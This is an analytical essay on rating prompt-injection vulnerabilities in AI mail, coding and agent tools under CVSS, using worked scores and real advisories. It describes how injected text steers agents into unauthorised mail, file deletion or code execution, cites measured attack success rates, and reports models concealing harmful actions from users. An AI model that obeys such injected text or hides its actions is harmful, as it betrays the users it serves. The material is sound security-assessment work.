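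For the mail assistant, the analyst could draw the line around the model, the application or the employee's whole account.

A model that only this assistant uses is part of the assistant, but a commercial model that serves thousands of applications is a separate product. Even so, the model can reach the mailbox only through the application's code, which carries out the model's requests without checking them with the employee. Scoring the model alone makes most sense when its supplier issues the record. The model is then like a software library, because the harm depends on the programs that use it.

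**The application** is the most natural choice of vulnerable system, since it is what the customer bought and what its supplier can repair. The mailbox then seems to be a subsequent system, because it has its own access controls and the employee can also open it in an ordinary mail program, so it does not exist solely for the assistant. Similarly, FIRST counts the browsers of a web application's visitors as subsequent systems.

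Other examples from FIRST support putting the mailbox inside the boundary. FIRST says an SQL injection flaw usually has no effect outside the vulnerable system, assuming that the web application and its database share credentials. The assistant and the mailbox similarly share an access token. FIRST also finds no subsequent impact when an application already gives users restricted access to shared resources, because there is "already a valid path across the trust boundary". The employee created such a path by connecting the assistant to the mailbox.

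This disagreement stems from the confused deputy problem. FIRST defines a subsequent system as one whose security policy the attack violates, so whether the mail server qualifies depends on what its policy is. The token check enforces a policy of accepting any request with a valid token, which the stranger has not violated. The company presumably wanted a broader policy that only the employee may send mail as the employee, which the stranger has violated.

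The analyst could also treat the employee's account, with everything the login opens, as one system. This is persuasive when the same supplier provides the assistant, mailbox and calendar under one set of access rules. It is harder to defend when the assistant also connects to another company's payment service, because the services don't all share the same security policies.

An agent that runs on a laptop with the user's own permissions is somewhat easier to score. FIRST gives the example of a simple PDF reader that lets an attacker damage other files on the same computer. It leaves scope unchanged because the reader has no access controls separate from those of the operating system. Scope would also stay unchanged for a coding agent that deletes the user's files. If the agent's developers add permission controls and an attacker gets past them, the analyst has a reason to say that scope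 has changed. In version 3.1, a High integrity impact would then score 8.6 instead of 7.5, so the agent with imperfect controls would score higher than the one with none.

The recipients of the message do not count as subsequent systems, because people are not systems. FIRST likewise treats the effect on users as secondary when a server crashes. A recipient's mailbox is a system, but it accepted the email as it was designed to, so the stranger does not seem to have broken any of its rules. If a recipient also has an assistant, and the message makes that assistant take an unsanctioned action, the attack has violated the policy of another system, which counts as a subsequent system.

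### How the boundary changes the score

Moving the boundary has opposite effects in the two CVSS versions. The table changes only where the damage falls and keeps the attack and the size of the impact the same. The version 4.0 figures use the method in Debian's *cvss4.py* and the score table in Debian's *constants4.py*, which is part of a Python package for calculating CVSS scores.

| High impact on | Where the damage falls | Version 3.1 | Version 4.0 |
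| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Integrity | Vulnerable system only | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Integrity | Other systems only | 8.6 | 7.7 |
| Integrity | Both | 8.6 | 9.2 |
| Integrity and confidentiality | Vulnerable system only | 9.1 | 9.3 |
| Integrity and confidentiality | Other systems only | 10.0 | 7.8 |
| Integrity and confidentiality | Both | 10.0 | 9.9 |

If the mailbox is outside the boundary, an attack that both reads and sends mail scores 10.0 in version 3.1 but 7.8 in version 4.0. If the mailbox is inside, the two scores are almost equal.

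The calculation behind the 7.7 shows how this happens. The flaw has no impact on the vulnerable system and a High impact elsewhere, which puts it in a group whose most severe member scores 7.9. That member has High impacts on all three properties of the other systems, while this flaw has only one, so it is four steps down out of a possible five. The next group down for subsequent impacts scores 6.9, a gap of 1.0, so the reduction for this set of metrics is 4/5 × 1.0 = 0.8. The method averages that with zero reductions for three other sets and subtracts the result, 0.2, from 7.9 to give 7.7.

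When the integrity loss is inside the vulnerable system, the starting group scores 8.8. The flaw is three steps down out of eight, and the gap to the next group is 0.8, so the reduction is 0.3. Averaging this over four sets again gives 0.075, and the result is 8.7. Most of the difference between 8.7 and 7.7 therefore comes from the starting groups, whose scores differ because FIRST's experts judged harm to the vulnerable system to be more severe than the same harm elsewhere.

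An analyst who wants to count damage to both the assistant and the mailbox needs to show that the assistant itself has lost integrity. For example, an attack might leave false instructions in the assistant's long-term memory, where they affect later requests. Without a change like this to the assistant, the mailbox may be the only system with altered data.

The boundary affects the scores for Low impacts much less. A Low integrity impact scores 5.3 in version 3.1, or 5.8 with changed scope, and 6.9 in version 4.0 on either side of the boundary. Version 4.0 also gives 6.9 to every other combination of Low impacts, because there is no lower group from which to calculate a reduction.

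A supplier that wanted a low score could put the mailbox inside the boundary in CVSS 3.1 and outside it in CVSS 4.0, and could cite FIRST's examples in support both times. The choice also affects the score in OWASP's AIVSS, which starts from the CVSS 4.0 score. A published vector shows where the supplier counted the impacts but not which systems it had in mind, so a supplier scoring an agent should name those systems in the advisory.

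### Purchases, deletions, settings and locks

Other actions raise different problems. The scores below are again based on the assumptions that the attack is remote and faces no obstacles, and that all the harm occurs inside the vulnerable system.

| Action | Integrity impact | Version 3.1 | Version 4.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adding a false calendar entry | Low | 5.3 | 6.9 |
| Buying a laptop with a saved card | Low | 5.3 | 6.9 |
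| Deleting a folder of client files | High | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Turning off two-step login | High | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Unlocking a door | High | 7.5 | 8.7 |

The calendar entry and the laptop purchase get the same score, although the user can delete the entry in seconds and may never recover the money spent on the laptop. The shop's database has gained one order and works normally. An analyst could rate the purchase's impact High because of the cost, but the score is supposed to exclude financial loss. A customer could set a High integrity requirement, since the shop account holds records of money transactions. With that setting, buying either the laptop or a $5 notebook would score 6.1 in version 3.1 and still 6.9 in version 4.0.

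For the deleted folder, 7.5 is the better version 3.1 score, because counting availability as well would contradict FIRST's example of the deleted web files. Many people would want to count it because the user can no longer open the files, which would raise the score to 9.1. The High impact rating behind the 7.5 score assumes that the files matter and that the user cannot easily restore them.

Turning off two-step login is a small change with potentially large effects. It removes a protection, which is a reasonable basis for High integrity impact, but the attacker still needs the password, so the analyst should not assume that the attacker can read the account. If the injected text instead makes the assistant forward all future mail to an outside address, this directly discloses the mail, and adding a High confidentiality impact gives a score of 9.1 in version 3.1 and 9.3 in version 4.0.

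An unlocked door could lead to physical injury, for which version 4.0 has special values. FIRST takes its categories from IEC 61508, an industrial safety standard:

| Category | Consequence |
| --- | --- |
| Negligible | Minor injuries at worst |
| Marginal | Major injuries to one or more people |
| Critical | One death |
| Catastrophic | More than one death |

A customer can set the modified integrity or availability impact on subsequent systems to Safety if it can predict that an attack may cause injuries in the marginal category or worse. For the door, this raises the score from 8.7 to 9.7. If the supplier had rated the integrity impact as Low, the score would rise from 6.9 to 8.9. The supplier can also mark a flaw as safety-related, but only in the supplemental metrics.

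Whether the value applies depends on where the lock is installed. Unlocking an empty shop would predictably lead to theft, which does not count as injury. In a care home, the same lock might keep a confused resident away from a busy road. The care home could reasonably score the flaw at 9.7 while the shop leaves it at 8.7. The supplier of a general-purpose assistant may not know that either customer has connected it to a lock. Version 3.1 has no equivalent value, but the care home could raise the score from 7.5 to 9.3 by setting a High integrity requirement.

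### Reversibility, number of people and permissions

No CVSS base metric covers whether a victim can undo an action. Version 4.0 has a supplemental Recovery metric with the values Automatic, User and Irrecoverable, but FIRST defines it in terms of restoring services. Sending a fraudulent message does not interrupt any service, so the metric does not clearly apply, even though nobody can take the message back. FIRST describes the supplemental impact metrics more broadly, as a way to help organisations separate out flaws that cause permanent damage or extreme recovery costs. On that basis, a customer might rate the flaw as Irrecoverable, but this would not change the score.

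Reversibility can still influence the choice between Low and High. If the product keeps deleted folders for 30 days and the assistant has no tool to empty the bin, every customer has that protection, and a supplier could reasonably use it to justify a Low integrity impact. Only some customers have backups, so backups belong in the environmental metrics.

The base score does not directly count the number of people affected. A fraudulent message to one contact scores the same as a message to 5,000. Version 4.0 also has only one set of impact values for all subsequent systems, even if the attack damages several. The supplemental Value Density metric comes closest, since it records how much an attacker gains from a single success. FIRST classes an attack on one email client as Diffuse and an attack on a central mail server as Concentrated. An assistant connected to one employee's mailbox would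 therefore be Diffuse and one with access to every mailbox in the company would be Concentrated, though both could have the same base score.

Broader permissions for the assistant can raise the base score by turning a limited loss into a total one, but only until the relevant impacts are rated High. If an attacker can already make an assistant read and rewrite an entire mailbox, giving the assistant access to payroll as well may not change the score, particularly if the analyst treats both as part of the same system.

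Customers grant different permissions, so suppliers have to choose which ones to assume. Under the reasonable worst case, a supplier assumes whatever permissions the attack needs, except for a setting it has explicitly told customers never to use. FIRST gives such a setting as its example of an unreasonable one. If the assistant normally asks for permission to read and send mail, the supplier should score a flaw in it as if customers had granted both.

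A customer that has granted the application less access can lower the impacts in its environmental score. FIRST recommends this for a service that normally runs with administrator rights but has reduced rights at one organisation. Suppose the supplier has rated the confidentiality and integrity impacts of a flaw in the mail assistant as High for the vulnerable system. A company that has limited the assistant to a folder of routine enquiries might change both to Low. The score would fall from 9.1 to 6.5 in CVSS 3.1, and from 9.3 to 6.9 in CVSS 4.0.

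## How hard the attack is when a model must be persuaded

The mail assistant's scores so far assume the easiest possible attack, in which a stranger attacks over the network, needs no account or help from a user, and meets no obstacles. In version 3.1, these assumptions account for 3.89 of the 5.3 points in the assistant's lowest score. Rejecting any one of them lowers that score by at least a point.

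### Network or local

FIRST reserves the Network value for software that is itself connected to the network. A program that only opens files normally gets Local, even if the file came from a remote attacker. Flashpoint's *Understanding CVSSv2 and CVSSv3* traces this rule to version 3 of CVSS and explains that an attacker has to trick somebody into opening a file in a PDF reader, rather than reaching the reader through the network layer.

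The rule is awkward for coding assistants because the same action by an attacker can receive different ratings. Suppose a developer downloads a repository (a project's folder of code) with an ordinary download tool and then asks an assistant on the same laptop to explain it. A file in the repository contains instructions that make the assistant delete the developer's work. FIRST describes a similar case, in which a browser saves a malicious document and a separate program opens it, and rates the flaw in the second program as Local. If the assistant fetches the repository itself, the rating becomes Network because the assistant contains the function that receives the malicious data.

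FIRST also says analysts should choose Network whenever an attack needs a network connection to succeed, even if it starts locally. Its example is a program on the victim's computer that an attacker tricks into sending sensitive data to a remote server. An instruction in a downloaded file would therefore be a local attack if it made the assistant delete files, and a network attack if it made the assistant upload a password. For a file that could do either, the reasonable worst case suggests Network.

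Suppliers have already had to make this choice. GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, a page in a European vulnerability database, lists two flaws in Eclipse Theia, a programming tool whose assistant could follow instructions hidden in a malicious repository. The supplier chose Local for both, which gave a version 4.0 score of 8.4. Both descriptions mention data leaking out, so the supplier could have justified Network, which would have given 8.6. The gap would be wider in version 3.1, where Local would give 7.8 and Network 8.8. The flaw in MoviePilot, whose assistant browses the web itself, is rated Network.

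The mail assistant collects messages from a mail server over the network, so Network is the right value. An add-in that read only mail already saved on the laptop would be closer to the PDF reader, and its score would fall from 5.3 to 4.0.

FIRST ranks Network highest because more people can carry out a remote attack than a local one. By that reasoning, a Local rating understates the threat to a coding assistant, since anyone can publish a repository. The developer has to download it, but the User Interaction metric already covers that step.

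### The attacker's privileges and the victim's

Privileges Required covers only the access the attacker has before the attack. The stranger who emails the mail assistant has none, so the value is None. The attack causes damage through the employee's access token, but that token counts only towards the impact metrics.

In the MoviePilot flaw, the attack ends with commands running under an administrator's session, but the attacker only has to put text where the assistant will read it. The record correctly lists Privileges Required as None, and the version 3.1 score is 8.8. An analyst who entered High because the commands need administrator rights would get 6.8. With that mistake, a confused deputy with more authority would get a lower score.

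If the attacker needs an ordinary account, Privileges Required is usually Low. GitLab chose Low for a flaw that let a logged-in user insert text into an AI agent's instructions and trigger commands that the system attributed to other users. But FIRST says an account that anyone can create generally does not count as a requirement. The software project nnU-Net ran an agent on every new issue opened by anyone on its GitHub page. Opening an issue requires a GitHub login, but the vulnerability record still lists the value as None.

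If a mail assistant ignores messages from outside the company, the attacker would first need a company account. Privileges Required would then be Low, and the score would fall from 5.3 to 4.3.

### Reading, asking and approving

The right value for User Interaction depends on how the employee uses the mail assistant:

| What happens before the message goes out | Version 3.1 | Version 4.0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
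| The assistant reads each email as it arrives and acts on it | None | None |
| The employee asks for a summary of the morning's mail | Required | Passive |
| The employee clicks "approve" on the outgoing message | Required | Active |

The first row is easy to defend. The nnU-Net agent started automatically whenever an issue appeared, and its record lists user interaction as None. Analysts have to assume whatever configuration the attack needs, so the employee's decision to switch on automatic reading during set-up does not count as interaction, though a supplier might argue that it does.

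The employee asks for a summary deliberately but does not choose to interact with the stranger's instructions. The request is therefore closer to viewing an altered web page, which FIRST counts as Passive. The records for MoviePilot and for Context7, a documentation service, also list Passive. The Context7 attack begins when a coding agent makes a routine request for information about a software library.

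Theia's records rate user interaction as Active, though the developer only has to open a repository and use the assistant. The supplier may have been thinking of FIRST's example of importing a file in a specific manner. Passive seems a better fit if opening repositories is an ordinary part of the developer's work.

If a user must approve the action, User Interaction should be scored as Active, because FIRST's examples of Active include accepting a prompt or security warning. This assumes that the attacker cannot bypass the consent step. A flaw in Amazon's Strands Agents Tools let a crafted prompt bypass it, so Amazon chose None.

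An employee who sees 40 approval requests a day may click through them without reading. The click still satisfies the wording of Active, but it is much like the involuntary interaction that Passive covers. Finite State's *All You Need Is Exploit Maturity*, a security company's commentary on a preview of version 4.0, says that user training can mitigate flaws that need Active interaction. Training helps only if the prompt contains something a trained person could notice. The employee has a fair chance to stop the fraud if the prompt shows the new bank details and the list of recipients, but not if it shows only "Continue?". An analyst could reasonably treat the second kind of prompt as Passive.

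The choice between Passive and Active interaction has little effect on the score. With a Low integrity impact, the version 4.0 score is 6.9 with no interaction, 5.3 with Passive and 5.1 with Active. Version 3.1 gives 4.3 for both kinds of interaction, so an attack that must get past a carefully read approval prompt scores the same as one that only needs the user to request a summary.

### Attacks that work only some of the time

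A conventional exploit, once written, often works every time. An injected instruction may work on one attempt and fail on the next, even if the text is identical, because models usually generate text with some randomness.

FIRST says that in CVSS version 4.0, Attack Complexity "does not relate to the amount of time or attempts" the attacker needs. Repeated attempts belong under Attack Requirements, which cover an attacker who must try several times to win a race condition. The model's randomness is a similar obstacle, so an injection that works only some of the time would score Low for Attack Complexity and Present for Attack Requirements.

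Complexity is also arguably High, because developers now train models specifically to ignore injected instructions. If that training counts as a security measure, finding words that defeat it fits the definition of High complexity. But for that rating, FIRST expects an attack to fail every time unless the attacker overcomes the measure. An injection that sometimes succeeds without any disguise does not meet that condition, though one that has to get past a filter might. The version 4.0 score is the same either way.

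Version 3.1 has only Attack Complexity. It is Low if the attacker "can expect repeatable success" and High if the attacker cannot succeed at will and must first invest measurable effort in preparation or execution. The Eclipse Foundation, the non-profit behind Theia, counts attacks that need multiple attempts as High. NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Zscaler, Inc. as of 10/11/2025* (2025) suggests a narrower reading. An NVD analyst changed a supplier's High to Low after finding no race condition, no installation-specific secret and no need to intercept traffic. Most injections involve none of these, so they would be Low on that reading.

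In practice, suppliers seem to prefer to rate attack complexity as Low. GCVE lists 19 records for this type of weakness. Of ten of these, all from 2026, nine have Low complexity and, where the supplier used version 4.0, no attack requirement. None of the ten descriptions includes a success rate. The tenth record, for a flaw in Strands Agents Tools, has an attack requirement in version 4.0 and High complexity in version 3.1. The record gives no reason, but it may have been scored this way because the attack needs two tools to work together. The attack requirement lowers the version 4.0 score only from 9.3 to 9.2, while High complexity lowers the version 3.1 score from 9.8 to 8.1.

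### Measured success rates

The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the application carries out the injected instruction. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured it in a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan AI, with a $40,000 prize pool. The paper's authors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, whose models were among the targets.

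Each of the 41 scenarios gave a model an innocent task, such as checking for urgent emails, and let the attacker control part of one item the model would read. The attacker could see the conversation so far and knew which harmful action to aim for. An attempt generally succeeded only if the model took that action and hid it from the user in its final reply. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded.

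| Group | Attack success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the least resistant | 8.5% |
| Agents that call tools | 4.8% |
| Agents that operate a computer through its screen | 3.1% |
| Coding agents | 2.5% |

These rates are too low for scoring an unauthorised action because they count only attempts in which the model also concealed the action, and CVSS does not require concealment. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and concealed it in about 53% of those, which gives the published 8.5%. The most resistant models took the action in 1% to 3% of attempts.

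In other respects the competition favoured the attackers, since outsiders rarely see a victim's conversation or know which tools the assistant has. Dziemian and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound on what an attacker can achieve in a single turn. But the attackers could not continue the conversation after the model replied. They also varied greatly in skill, so an average over all their attempts is a poor guide to what an expert could do.

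Most of the models date from 2025, but newer ones are still vulnerable. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports OpenAI's October figures, which show that the model resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones. Its 2.87% failure rate on indirect injections is not comparable with the competition's rates because the tests were different. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from PromptArmor, which sells AI security services, reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.

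The attack's success depends on the surrounding text as well as the model. Emerging Evaluations Project's *The blind sentinel* describes tests in which models summarised logs containing injected instructions. With one poisoned log in a batch of 10, the attack succeeded in 60.4% of runs. With several poisoned logs in a batch of 100, it succeeded in 1.2%, although the injected text reached the model every time. A mail assistant might likewise be easier to fool when there is little other mail. The attacker cannot control how much other mail arrives, which is another reason to record an attack requirement.

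Researchers need to change one thing at a time to separate such effects. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) presents an isolated-variable method for doing this, based on a study of 14 models.

### Fifty attempts

A low success rate offers limited protection if the attacker can keep trying. Suppose each email has a 5% chance of making the assistant send the fraudulent message, and each attempt is independent of the others. The chance that all 50 emails fail is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, so the chance of at least one success is:

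1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%

The same calculation applies if the stranger sends one email to each of 50 employees. At 0.5% per attempt, 50 emails give a 22% chance of success, and the stranger would need about 510 to reach 92%.

Requiring an employee's approval lowers the CVSS score by the same amount however carefully the employee checks, but the actual reduction in risk depends on that care. In the same calculation, if the employee approves nine out of ten fraudulent messages from habit, the success rate per email drops from 5% to 4.5%, and the chance that at least one of 50 emails succeeds drops only from 92% to 90%. If the employee catches nine out of ten, that chance drops to 22%.

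Real attempts are unlikely to be independent. Suppose one injected text in ten works half the time and the other nine never work. The average success rate is 5%, as before. A stranger who sends 50 different texts still has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once, but one who picks a text at random and sends it 50 times has only about a 10% chance.

Attackers also learn from their results. In the competition, success against several models rose more steeply after attackers apparently found an effective strategy. One template, which presented the task as a simulation, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models after only small changes. But a burst of strange emails may alert the employee or lead the company to block the sender, making later attempts less likely to succeed.

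If the mail assistant is on public sale, the stranger can also buy a copy and test injections against it until one works. At 0.5% per attempt this takes 200 tries on average, and none of them reaches the victim. Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, and at least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models, even though those models had resisted most attempts. If such an injection works half the time, sending it twice gives a 75% chance of success.

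The competition therefore provides two rates analysts could use, one for all attempts and one for attacks that have already worked. The second is the better basis for a CVSS score because FIRST tells analysts to assume that the attacker has perfect knowledge of the flaw and to ignore how anyone discovered it. FIRST also says there is no attack requirement if the exploit works in "all or most instances". It gives no percentage, but "most" presumably means more than half. On this reading, the supplier should run its best injection many times in realistic conditions and record an attack requirement only if the injection usually fails.

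The objection is that this ignores differences between products. An attacker may find a working injection for one assistant in ten minutes and need a month for another. Under version 3.1, the month could count as preparation effort, and under version 4.0 it could count as High complexity if the attacker spent it defeating the model's training. The argument is reasonable, but the metric has only two values, so it would treat a day's extra work the same as a year's.

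### A new model behind the same application

A supplier can replace the model behind an assistant without changing anything else. To test how much the choice of model matters, Dziemian and colleagues collected 2,679 successful attacks from the competition and ran them against every model. The attacks worked 2.5% of the time on Claude Opus 4.5 and 53% of the time on Qwen3 VL 235B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the injected instructions in 45% of cases, and its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, did so in 16%. Part of that improvement may be due to the choice of attacks, since some were developed against the older model and none against the newer one.

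A more capable model is not necessarily safer. Across the competition, the correlation between attack success rates and models' scores on a test of scientific reasoning was weak and not statistically significant (r = −0.31, p = 0.3). Gemini 2.5 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on that test, but attackers succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. A supplier that switches models to save money or gain speed could make an old injection work again.

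FIRST lets suppliers publish several base scores for one flaw if it affects different versions or platforms differently. In its example, a newer operating system has protections that raise Attack Complexity from Low to High. The supplier of the mail assistant could similarly publish one score for the version with the old model and another for the version with the new one, so that each score stays constant over time, as base scores are supposed to. It would have to specify which version each score covers. If it published only one score, that would have to be the highest.

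The same approach works when customers choose the model themselves. The supplier would score the assistant as if it ran on the least resistant model it supports, and a customer using a more resistant one could lower the score through the environmental metrics.

Cloud services are harder to assess because a provider may update a model without changing the name or version that the customer sees. GCVE includes advice to run each test several times and to test again whenever a developer adopts a new model or changes a model's weights. A supplier that lowers a score because of an attack requirement should follow that advice and revise the score if the results change.

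A large improvement in a model's resistance to injection may not change the score. An injection that works 45% of the time and one that works 16% of the time both usually fail, so both have an attack requirement. The flaw also remains, because a stranger's text can still reach a model that has permission to send mail. Replacing the model is therefore a poor reason to withdraw the record.

### The mail assistant's scores

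The next table combines these choices for the mail assistant. It assumes that the attacker works over the network without an account and that the damage occurs inside the vulnerable system. The "unreliable" rows use High attack complexity in version 3.1 and an attack requirement in version 4.0. User interaction is Passive in version 4.0.

| Obstacles | Exploitability in version 3.1 | Low integrity, version 3.1 | High integrity and confidentiality, version 3.1 | Low integrity, version 4.0 |
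| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3.89 | 5.3 | 9.1 | 6.9 |
| User interaction | 2.84 | 4.3 | 8.1 | 5.3 |
| Unreliable | 2.22 | 3.7 | 7.4 | 6.3 |
| Both | 1.62 | 3.1 | 6.8 | 2.3 |

For the last row in version 3.1, exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.44 × 0.85 × 0.62 = 1.62. Adding the Low integrity impact of 1.41 gives 3.03, which rounds up to 3.1. High complexity reduces exploitability by 43%, because its multiplier is 0.44 instead of 0.77, and the reduction is the same whether the injection works on one attempt in three or one in a thousand.

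In version 4.0, unreliability alone lowers the Low integrity score by 0.6, and user interaction alone lowers it by 1.6. Together they lower it by 4.6, because the combination falls into a group that FIRST's experts considered much less severe. The flaw drops from the top of the Medium band to Low, even if the only change is that the employee asks for a summary and the injection works on two attempts in five. If a stranger sent five such emails and the employee asked for a summary after each one, the chance of at least one injection working would be 92%, assuming the attempts were independent.

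The first row best fits an assistant that can act on mail as it arrives, if testing shows that a known injection usually works. If the product reads mail only when the employee asks, the second row applies. This assistant has broad permissions to read and send mail, so those rows give version 3.1 scores of 9.1 and 8.1. A supplier that also claims the injection is unreliable should publish the success rate, the number of runs and the model tested, so that customers can judge whether the lower score still applies to the version they use.

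## Real flaws and the scores they did or did not receive

The mail assistant is hypothetical, but CNAs have had to publish and defend scores for flaws in real products. The five flaws below all let an attacker's text steer a model into taking some action, and their scores range from 7.8 to 10.0.

The official record of the flaw in GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, is MITRE's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025). Two flaws are in the same component of Flowise, a drag-and-drop tool for building LLM applications. Their records, from April and August 2026, are in OpenCVE's *Flowise* (2026) and MITRE's *Flowise* (2026). The other two flaws are in PraisonAI, a framework for building agents. Their details come from Lutra Security's *PraisonAI before 1.6.78 Remote Code Execution via CodeAgent* (2026) and OSV's *PraisonAI before 4.6.78 Prompt Injection Defense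 Bypass* (2026).

| Flaw | What an attacker could make the application do | Scored by | Vector (impacts in words) | Score | Deciding metric |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copilot, CVE-2025-53773 | Run code on the developer's computer | Microsoft | 3.1: AV:L/AC:L/PR:N/UI:R, scope unchanged, all impacts High | 7.8 | Attack Vector: Local |
| Flowise, CVE-2026-41264 | Run a Python script on the server | GitHub | 4.0: AV:N/AC:H/AT:P/PR:N/UI:N, all impacts High on the vulnerable system and None on others | 9.2 | No impact on subsequent systems |
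| Flowise, CVE-2026-70477 | Run a Python script on the server | GitHub | 4.0: AV:N/AC:H/AT:P/PR:N/UI:N, all impacts High on the vulnerable system and on others | 9.5 | High impact on subsequent systems |
| PraisonAI, CVE-2026-61447 | Run Python code and reveal stored secrets | VulnCheck | 4.0: AV:N/AC:L/AT:N/PR:N/UI:N, all impacts High on the vulnerable system and on others | 10.0 | No obstacles to the attack |
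| PraisonAI, CVE-2026-61439 | Reveal its instructions and call tools | VulnCheck | 4.0: AV:N/AC:L/AT:N/PR:N/UI:N, High confidentiality impact on the vulnerable system and no other impact | 8.7 | Integrity: None |

Only Microsoft scored its own product. GitHub assigns identifiers for many open-source projects, and VulnCheck is a security company that also acts as a CNA. Microsoft's score is the lowest of the five, but it uses version 3.1 and describes a different kind of attack, so the table is not evidence that suppliers score their own products leniently.

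### Copilot at 7.8 and at 9.6

Microsoft's description classifies the Copilot flaw as command injection that lets an attacker run code locally, and does not mention a language model. The record refers to prompt injection only in the URL of a linked post by a researcher, so a search of CVE descriptions for "prompt injection" would miss this flaw.

The flaw's title includes the word "remote", although its CVSS attack vector is Local. Microsoft explains in its advisory that "remote" refers to the attacker's location and that the attack itself takes place on the victim's machine. CIRCL, Luxembourg's incident response centre, reproduces the advisory in *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability*. The Local rating is consistent with FIRST's rule for programs that open downloaded files.

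A score of 9.6 also circulates for this flaw. Microsoft's vector cannot produce that figure, but changing two of its metrics does:

| | Scope unchanged | Scope changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attack Vector: Local | 7.8 | 8.6 |
| Attack Vector: Network | 8.8 | 9.6 |

A Network attack vector would be reasonable if Copilot itself fetched the attacker's text from the internet. Changed scope is harder to justify, because code that runs with the developer's own permissions is like the PDF reader in FIRST's example, unless the attack also got past access controls in Copilot itself. Together, the two changes move the flaw from High to Critical, so a team that patches critical flaws first would prioritise it differently depending on which score it had read.

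Microsoft also filled in the temporal metrics, which many suppliers leave out. It recorded that an official fix existed and that exploit code was unproven, which lowers the score from 7.8 to 6.8 (7.8 × 0.91 × 0.95, rounded up). The record links to a public account of the flaw, so a customer should check whether exploit code is still unproven before using the lower score.

### Two views of persuading a model

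In both the August flaw in Flowise and the first PraisonAI flaw, an attacker's prompt leads the model to write Python code, which the application then runs without a sandbox. The two flaws' vectors differ only in Attack Complexity and Attack Requirements. GitHub counted both metrics as obstacles to the attack and arrived at 9.5, while VulnCheck counted neither and arrived at 10.0.

There is some basis for Flowise's slightly lower score. Flowise checked the model's script against a list of forbidden code, and High complexity is meant for attacks that have to get past a security measure like this. PraisonAI's component had no validation.

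The attack requirement is harder to explain. A Flowise application is vulnerable only if it includes the CSV Agent component, but analysts are supposed to assume whatever configuration the attack needs. GitHub may have been thinking of the model, which has to comply with the attacker's request. If so, the PraisonAI flaw should also have had an attack requirement, since its model has to comply too. Neither CNA published a success rate that would settle the matter. GitHub's choice did not affect the score, which would have been 9.5 with only one obstacle.

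The disagreement over the April flaw is larger. GitHub recorded the same two obstacles and gave the flaw a version 4.0 score of 9.2, but CVEFeed's *Flowise* lists a version 3.1 score of 9.8. No version 3.1 vector with High complexity can score above 9.0, so whoever assigned the 9.8 must have rated the attack's complexity Low. With High complexity and unchanged scope, the version 3.1 score would be 8.1.

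The two Flowise descriptions don't explain why the August flaw is scored as harming other systems and the April one is not. Both flaws let an attacker run commands with the permissions of the account that runs the server. Either GitHub's analysts knew more about the August flaw, or two people applied the same definition differently.

Zero Day Initiative's advisory *Flowise CSV Agent Prompt Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) confirms that the attacker needs no login. It points to the same fix as the August record but places the fault at an earlier step, where Flowise puts untrusted text into the prompt. Filtering that text might stop some attacks, but a sandbox would limit the damage even if the injection fully succeeded.

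The August record is inconsistent about which versions are affected, and this may matter more to a customer than a few tenths of a point. The description gives 3.1.3 as the first fixed version, but the affected-versions field covers only releases before 3.1.2. A scanner that relied on that field would treat version 3.1.2 as safe.

### An unauthorised action scored as a leak

The second PraisonAI flaw most resembles the mail assistant case. PraisonAI has a filter that checks for six kinds of suspicious text, including attempts to override the model's instructions or manipulate payments. By default, it blocked text only if at least three checks fired. If just one fired, the filter rated the threat as high, logged a warning and passed the text to the model unchanged.

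The consequences of an attack depend on the agent. *CVE-2026-61439* (2026), by the security company OffSeq, reproduces the project's advisory, which lists exposure of the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), leaks from the session, unauthorised tool calls and, if the agent has payment tools, manipulated transactions. VulnCheck's description also mentions unauthorised tool calls, but its vector has High confidentiality impact and no integrity impact, which would fit an attacker who could only read data. The version 3.1 vector in AKAOMA's *CVE-2026-61439 Vulnerability Analysis & Exploit Details* (2026) has the same two ratings and gives a score of 7.5.

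FIRST tells analysts who score a library to assume that programs will use it in a reasonably dangerous way. VulnCheck seems to have done this for confidentiality, since many system prompts contain nothing secret and their exposure would barely justify a High rating. Making the same assumption about tools would raise the integrity impact to High as well, even if, as VulnCheck could argue, many agents built with the PraisonAI framework have no tools capable of doing damage. The score would then rise from 8.7 to 9.3, or from 7.5 to 9.1 in CVSS 3.1.

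If VulnCheck had counted the unauthorised actions instead of the leak, the score would still have been 8.7, because the formulas treat losses of integrity and confidentiality alike. If leaving out the actions was a mistake, it matters when a customer adjusts the score. A company whose agent makes payments would naturally set a High integrity requirement. But because VulnCheck set the integrity impact to None, that requirement would not change the score unless the company noticed the omission and overrode the impact itself.

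Three other PraisonAI records appeared on the same day, 11 July 2026. One is the 10.0 in the table. Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, lists the other two. *CVE-2026-61445* (INCIBE, 2026) describes a flaw that lets an attacker's prompt write files anywhere and run shell commands with the highest privileges, and it scores 9.4 in CVSS 4.0. *CVE-2026-61426* (INCIBE, 2026), which scores 8.8, describes a flaw that let outsiders read agents' instructions and run the agents without logging in, but its official type is "Information Leak / Disclosure".

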